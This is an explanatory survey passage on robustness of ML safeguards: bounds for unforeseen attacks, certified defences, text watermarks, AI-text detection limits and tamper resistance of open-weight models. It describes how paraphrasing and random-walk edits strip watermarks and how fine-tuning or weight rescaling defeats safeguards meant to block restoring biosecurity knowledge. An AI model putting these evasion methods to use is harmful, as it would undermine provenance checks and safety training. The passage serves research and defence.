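Mintun and colleagues found that a network's internal representation of an image helps predict which corruptions the network can handle. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) uses a similar idea to limit how much worse a network does against an unforeseen attack than against the attacks it was trained on.

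Let *S* be the family of changes used in training, and *T* a larger family that includes everything in *S*. For each picture, take the two versions allowed by *T* whose internal features are furthest apart, and measure the distance between them. The average of this distance over all pictures is the variation, *V*(*T*). Dai and colleagues prove that

*L*(*T*) − *L*(*S*) ≤ *ρσV*(*T*)

where *L* is the average loss under the worst change in each family. The number *σ* limits how quickly the classifier's output can change as the features change, and *ρ* limits how quickly the loss can change with the output. If *ρσ* is 2 and the variation is 0.1, the new attack can raise the loss by at most 0.2.

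A designer can't measure *V*(*T*) for an attack nobody has thought of, only *V*(*S*) for the attack used in training. The result is therefore useful only if the new attack can't move the features much further than the training attack does, which isn't always the case. Suppose training changes only the first pixel of each picture. The classifier can learn to ignore that pixel and rely on the second, which makes *V*(*S*) zero, but an attack on the second pixel could still move the features a long way.

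Dai and colleagues prove that if the features are a linear function of the pixels that responds to every direction of change, low variation under the training attack limits the variation under certain larger attacks. They don't know whether this holds for neural networks in general. In 315 saved versions of networks for each of two training attacks, the variation under larger attacks stayed below a fixed multiple of the variation under the training attack. But those larger attacks were also pixel changes of limited size, so the result provides little evidence about fog or warping.

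Dai and colleagues then added a penalty on *V*(*S*) to ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against the training attack was about 48% with or without the penalty. The penalty raised accuracy from 2.5% to only 12.6% against an opponent who could also warp the picture, recolour it or make larger pixel changes, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.8% to 72.9%. They also warn that their limit can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

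### Three ways to widen coverage

A designer who doesn't know which attack to expect can train on more transformations, train a second network to find damaging ones, or disturb the model's internal activations. Mintun and colleagues tested one method of each kind on random corruptions. AugMix mixes several simple edits, ANT learns a damaging kind of noise, and DeepAugment alters a network's internal representation of the training picture. The figures are error rates in percent.

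| Training | Standard corruptions | Unfamiliar corruptions | Improvement on each, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9, 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3, 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5, 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1, 9.4 |

AugMix and DeepAugment kept nearly 60% of their improvement on the unfamiliar corruptions, while ANT kept about 40%. ANT can vary the noise but can't produce a blur or a warp, which may explain why less of its improvement carried over. The comparison is rough because the ANT and DeepAugment models came from other teams with different training settings. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix worked best on both sets, so the two methods seem to address partly different weaknesses.

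Adding transformations is the simplest approach, and for random corruptions it takes little computing. Mintun and colleagues found that irrelevant edits did little harm as long as the training also included a relevant one. Simulated attacks take more computing, in proportion to their number, because the program has to run each one on every picture. Training on several attacks can also cause the conflicts that Tramèr and Boneh describe. AugMix avoids most of these problems but gives much less protection against an opponent. In Kang and colleagues' tests, it raised the score against unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, well below the 50.7 that adversarial training reached.

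A learned adversary, such as RADAR's paraphraser, saves the designer from listing every damaging change, but its design limits which changes it can produce. The designer also has to train two networks together and check that the adversary stays strong enough to be useful.

Disturbing the internal activations requires no list of edits either, and it can imitate damage from many sources. It may be especially useful in deeper layers, where *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) found fewer features that survive noise and fog. It is hard to choose a limit on the size of the disturbance, because a distance between activations doesn't translate easily into an amount of cropping or fine-tuning. A real attack can exceed a limit that is too small, as longer fine-tuning can with Vaccine. Training with too large a limit may reduce accuracy by making the model resist changes that no real input could cause.

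Dai and colleagues tested an intermediate method, which alters the picture but measures the size of the alteration using a neural network's activations. With a small limit on this size, the classifier was only 2.1% accurate against an opponent who could choose among four kinds of attack. Adding their penalty on variation raised this to 24.9%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by only 1.5 points, but accuracy against the faint attack alone fell from 38.8% to 31.4%.

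To test whether any of these methods extends protection to other transformations, a designer needs transformations that were not used in training. Mintun and colleagues recommend splitting transformations into development and final test sets, as researchers already do with images, and making sure the two sets are dissimilar. Kang and colleagues similarly advise against training on their six attacks, because the attacks would then no longer be unforeseen.

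## When can robustness to a family of transformations be proved or ruled out?

A designer can sometimes prove robustness when the family of transformations is precisely defined and limited, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees. When an adversary may make any change that leaves the result usable, there are proofs that some safeguards must fail. A proof covers every transformation in its family, while tests on held-out transformations can miss one that defeats the safeguard. But each proof rests on assumptions that a real adversary may not satisfy.

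### Certifying rotations

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) showed how to prove that rotating a picture will not change a classifier's answer. The classifier rotates each picture by many random angles, classifies every version, and gives the most common answer. Earlier work on randomised smoothing added random noise to the pixels instead of the angle.

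Suppose the random angles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Let *p* be the share of random rotations that the winning class gets, and *q* the share that the runner-up gets. If someone rotates the picture beforehand, the answer stays the same for every angle up to

(*σ*/2) (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into a position on the standard normal curve. With noise of 10 degrees and a class that wins 90% of the samples, the runner-up gets at most 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the answer holds for rotations up to about 12.8 degrees.

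The formula comes from the least favourable case. Suppose the class wins at every total angle below 12.8 degrees and loses at every angle above. It then wins 90% of the draws when they centre on zero, but only half when an opponent rotates the picture by 12.8 degrees and so moves the centre to 12.8. With any other pattern of wins that gives the same 90%, it would take at least as large a rotation to bring the class down to half.

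More noise does not always extend the guarantee. Doubling it to 20 degrees would double the certified angle if the classifier still chose the same class for 90% of the samples, but larger rotations are harder to classify. If that share fell to 70%, the certified angle would be about 10.5 degrees, smaller than with 10 degrees of noise.

The classifier also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of samples. Even if a class wins all 100 samples, the designer can be 99.9% confident only that its true share is above about 93.3%, which certifies 15 degrees. The certificate therefore holds with high confidence rather than certainty, and every answer requires running the classifier many times.

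This calculation assumes that rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives the same result as rotating it by 30, which is not quite true of digital pictures. Each rotation blends neighbouring pixels (interpolation), so rotating the picture back does not restore the original. Fischer and colleagues calculate a limit on this error and add a second layer of random noise, this time to the pixels, to make the classifier robust to errors of that size. If the limit has probability *ρ* of failing, they subtract *ρ* from *p* and add it to *q*. With *ρ* at 1%, the 12.8 degrees in the example fall to 12.3.

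The strongest version of their method calculates the limit separately for each picture the classifier receives. This is slow because the classifier never has the unrotated original, so the calculation must cover every original that could have produced the picture. A faster version estimates the limit from training pictures, but its guarantee may not hold for an unusual picture. Fischer and colleagues certified half of their test pictures from Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of ImageNet, against rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. In 2021 Linyi Li and colleagues extended this kind of proof to other transformations, including blur and changes of size.

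These certificates cover angles that a search like Engstrom and colleagues' grid of 775 combinations might skip. But they cover only the stated family, so a certificate for rotations gives no protection against a sticker, a mirror image or a faint change to the pixels. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a classifier can have one for a wrong answer.

### Watermarks built from error-correcting codes

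A text watermark can get a robustness guarantee from the way it encodes its message. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can still read it after some of the symbols change. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) constructed codes whose encoded messages also look random to anyone without a secret key. A language model normally picks each word at random, weighted by its probabilities. In a watermarked model, one of these encoded messages guides the choices instead.

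Predictable text carries a weaker mark, and a fully predictable answer carries none. Suppose a model writes only zeros and ones. When both are equally likely, it can copy the next bit of the code. When 1 has a 90% chance, copying would produce too many zeros, so the model writes 1 whenever the code has a 1, and 80% of the time when the code has a 0. Overall, it still writes 1 in 90% of cases, and its output matches the code 60% of the time, compared with 50% without the mark.

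The detector looks for patterns that only the holder of the key knows. Suppose the key lists 1,000 rules, each stating that three particular bits add up to an even number. Unmarked text would satisfy about 500 of them, give or take 16. If an editor flips each bit of a perfect coded message with probability *e*, each rule still holds with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)³

With 10% of the bits flipped, the text satisfies about 756 rules, so the mark is still obvious. With 25% flipped, it satisfies about 563, still well above chance. Real codes need rules with more bits, because an opponent could find three-bit rules by searching. But longer rules break more easily. With ten-bit rules, flipping 10% of the bits leaves only about 554 satisfied, so making the rules harder to find either makes the mark less robust or requires longer texts.

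Christ and Gunn prove that their mark survives cropping and a constant rate of random substitutions and deletions, without training on edited text. The mark's secrecy depends on the assumption that no computer can efficiently solve certain systems of equations in which some of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers already rely on assumptions of this kind.

An opponent can choose its edits deliberately, though, and can also insert words. Insertions are hard to handle because one extra word at the start shifts every later word out of position. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, address this by having each symbol point to a numbered position in an underlying code, so its place in the text matters much less. Their family of transformations includes every combination of substitutions, insertions and deletions up to a fixed fraction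 of the text's length. The main limitation is that some of their results need a language model with a very large vocabulary, which must grow with the level of security required. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) continues work on these edits.

A paraphrase can easily exceed any fixed rate of edits. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, paraphrased watermarked news articles of about 300 tokens. At 1% false positives, one watermark's detector, which tolerates some insertions and deletions, found 98.8% of the marked articles before paraphrasing, 53.2% after one paraphrase and 26.4% after five. Repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate for another watermark, which favours words from a secret list, from 99.3% to 9.7%. Neither watermark uses a pseudorandom code, so these figures don't measure Christ and Gunn's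 method, but they suggest that a guarantee for a limited rate of edits would often not apply to paraphrased text.

Trained image watermarks, by contrast, can be robust in tests without any proof of robustness. SynthID-O's watermark survived a wide range of edits almost intact, but no proof guarantees that it will survive even the edits used in its training.

### Why a strong watermark may be impossible

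*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, and as strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. Code-based watermarks are weak, so their guarantees do not contradict the proof that strong watermarks are impossible.

The proof rests on two premises about the attacker:

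- The attacker can judge whether one output answers the prompt as well as another.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long series of them can eventually reach most good outputs.

The attacker keeps making such changes and rejects any that lower the quality. After enough of them, the result no longer depends on the starting text, so it contains no trace of the secret key. A detector can then flag it only as often as it flags unmarked text. If the false positive rate is 1%, the attack succeeds about 99% of the time.

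The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermarking method the company used. The altered text also doesn't have to mean the same as the original, so this attacker has more freedom than a paraphraser. For example, a student who wants to cheat needs only an essay that would get the same grade.

Zhang and colleagues defend the first premise by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing it, and that the watermarked model could do the checking itself. This argument is convincing for a short essay but weaker for a long technical answer, where a small change can introduce an error that the attacker cannot recognise. These errors can also build up. If one in every 100 changes the attacker keeps is a harmful one that the checker wrongly accepted, 300 kept changes would introduce about three faults. Zhang and colleagues expect the premise to become easier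 to satisfy as models improve.

The second premise fails if a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. But no company could watermark that answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a watermark with a 1% false positive rate has to steer the model towards about 1% of the good outputs, which is only possible if there are many good outputs.

Even when a prompt has many good answers, small changes may not connect them. Suppose the good answers fall into 1,000 groups, and every series of small changes from one group to another passes through bad answers. A watermark that chooses among the groups could survive any number of small changes. The attacker would then need a larger change, such as rewriting the whole answer.

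Even when both premises hold, the attacker may need to make an impractical number of changes. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), a reply to the theorem, also considers an attacker who must maintain a minimum quality, and calculates that aiming for the median quality limits the attacker to roughly half the maximum success rate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three text watermarks. Each watermark's detector measures how many standard deviations a text scores above the value expected for unwatermarked text, and a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false positives. The average score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the first watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the second and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the third. Since the first average ended just below the threshold, many texts with that watermark were probably still above it. GPT-4 rated the original texts slightly better, by less than 0.1 on a scale from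 −1 to 1. That comparison included only successful attacks, so it may understate the loss of quality.

The theorem does not rule out watermarks with more modest aims. Zhang and colleagues note that a weak watermark can still keep AI-generated text out of training data or make cheating less convenient.

### A ceiling on detecting AI text

Detectors that do not rely on a watermark face a different limit, which depends on how much human and machine writing overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues measure the difference between the two with total variation (TV). TV is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the chance that a machine's text belongs to the set and the chance that a human's does. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

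A detector flags some set of texts, so the share of machine texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. At a false positive rate of *f*, it can therefore catch at most *f* + TV of the machine texts, or all of them if that sum is above 1. Averaging this limit over every value of *f* from 0 to 1 gives the ceiling

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most machine texts caught at 1% false positives |
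|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

As the last row shows, a school can catch 90% of machine-written essays while flagging 1% of human ones only if the two kinds of writing hardly overlap.

The formula holds for any two sources of text, so the dispute is over how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as language models improve. To estimate it, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared how often sequences of those groups appeared in web text and in the output of four versions of GPT-2. Larger versions came closer to the web text. This is weak evidence about the full texts, because replacing words with five broad groups hides most of the differences a detector could use.

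Results from recent detectors suggest that TV is still very high for undisguised text. In Epoch AI's 2026 tests, two commercial detectors made almost no errors in distinguishing human passages from ones that models wrote from a short prompt. By the same inequality, TV for those kinds of passage was probably close to 0.99. The ceiling matters more once someone rewrites text to evade detection, which can lower TV. A watermark can raise it again by making the model's text statistically unusual.

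In 2023 Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied that reliable detection is possible even when TV is small, if the detector has enough text. Suppose 60% of a machine's sentences have some feature, compared with 40% of a human's. For one sentence, TV is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.68. If the detector has 25 independent sentences and flags any text in which at least 13 have the feature, it catches about 85% of machine texts and flags about 15% of human ones. TV for the 25 sentences together is about 0.69, which raises the ceiling to 0.95.

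This reply is consistent with Sadasivan and colleagues' formula, because TV is larger for longer texts. How much the extra length helps in practice depends on how much separate evidence each sentence provides. Sentences in one essay share a topic and style, so 25 of them provide less information than 25 independent samples. Combining several essays helps only if the same person or model wrote them all. If an evader completely removes the difference between human and AI text, TV is zero at any length.

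### Can anyone prove tamper resistance?

No guarantee can cover unlimited fine-tuning, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could remove any safeguard in a model's released weights by replacing those weights with random ones and training from scratch. A designer can at most hope to achieve Henderson and colleagues' original goal of leaving the attacker no better off than with an untrained network. The existing proofs concern more limited attackers and mostly deal with how quickly fine-tuning works.

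Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analysed model immunization for linear models. The condition number is the ratio of the harmful-task loss's curvature in its most sharply curved direction to its curvature in its flattest direction. The attacker has to take steps small enough for the most sharply curved direction, so progress along the flattest one can be very slow when this ratio is large.

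*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high condition number is not enough by itself to slow an attacker's training. Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, and the harmful loss is ½(100*x*² + *y*²), which has a condition number of 100. The attacker uses gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. If the developer releases the model at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, the gradient has size 1 and each step removes 1% of the remaining distance to the minimum, so 37% is left after 100 steps. If the developer releases it at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, the gradient has size 100 and the attacker reaches zero loss in one step.

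Nguyen and colleagues therefore argue that a developer needs both a high condition number, *κ*, and small gradients. For most of the allowed step sizes, they prove that the share of the harmful loss remaining after *t* steps is at least

(1 − 1/*κ*)³ᵗ

minus an amount that grows with the gradients. With *κ* at 1,000 and negligible gradients, at least 74% of the loss would remain after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the guaranteed share is practically zero, so the proof promises a delay at best. It also assumes plain gradient descent on a loss shaped like a single bowl, which does not describe a real language model.

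Another proof, in *SDD* (2025), shows that harmful fine-tuning can make a model lose its general ability if the model was designed to do so, but the proof holds only under three assumptions and for some settings of the model. The fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues reviewed also assume a limited attacker. Developers cannot rely on ordinary fine-tuning to preserve a safeguard either. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the first updates may avoid the directions that matter for safety, but gradient descent does not ensure that later updates do.

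A proof that fine-tuning will be slow also has to hold for every equivalent version of the model that an attacker could easily produce. In their work on information removal, Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights in the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their outputs. They then fine-tuned filtered and unfiltered models on biosecurity questions for 293 steps, using three random seeds.

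| Model | Rescaling | Steps to first reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | To slow learning | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | None | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | To speed learning | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling let the filtered model learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. Some of the resistance that filtering seemed to provide may therefore have come from how the weights were scaled. Filtering may also have some effect of its own, since the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points lower on new questions. These attacks were also much shorter than the 10,000-step attacks in the original study,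 which is another reason not to rule out such an effect.

Deliberate rescaling can slow fine-tuning much further. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpecDef, which enlarges parts of selected weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The loss on harmful training data then curves so sharply that steps of a normal size wreck the model, while smaller steps have almost no effect. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to restore biosecurity knowledge to an eight-billion-weight Llama model failed at all five learning rates tested. Ten earlier defences all failed the same kind of test. Even much larger multipliers changed the model's scores on general tests by no more than about a point.

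But the same paper proves that an attacker who understands the defence can restore fast learning by making the model larger. The required size grows far more slowly than the multiplier. On a small model with every layer protected, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took about four times as many weights, and undoing one of 10 million took about ten times as many. This limit applies to any method that slows training through the size of the weight matrices, which the paper argues is the only way to slow it without bound in standard networks.

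They still consider such methods useful against accidental damage to safeguards, although SpecDef currently blocks harmless fine-tuning too. To defend against a determined attacker, they suggest studying hardware checks and forms of encryption that restrict what people can do with a model. Developers would then no longer release ordinary weights that anyone can change at will.
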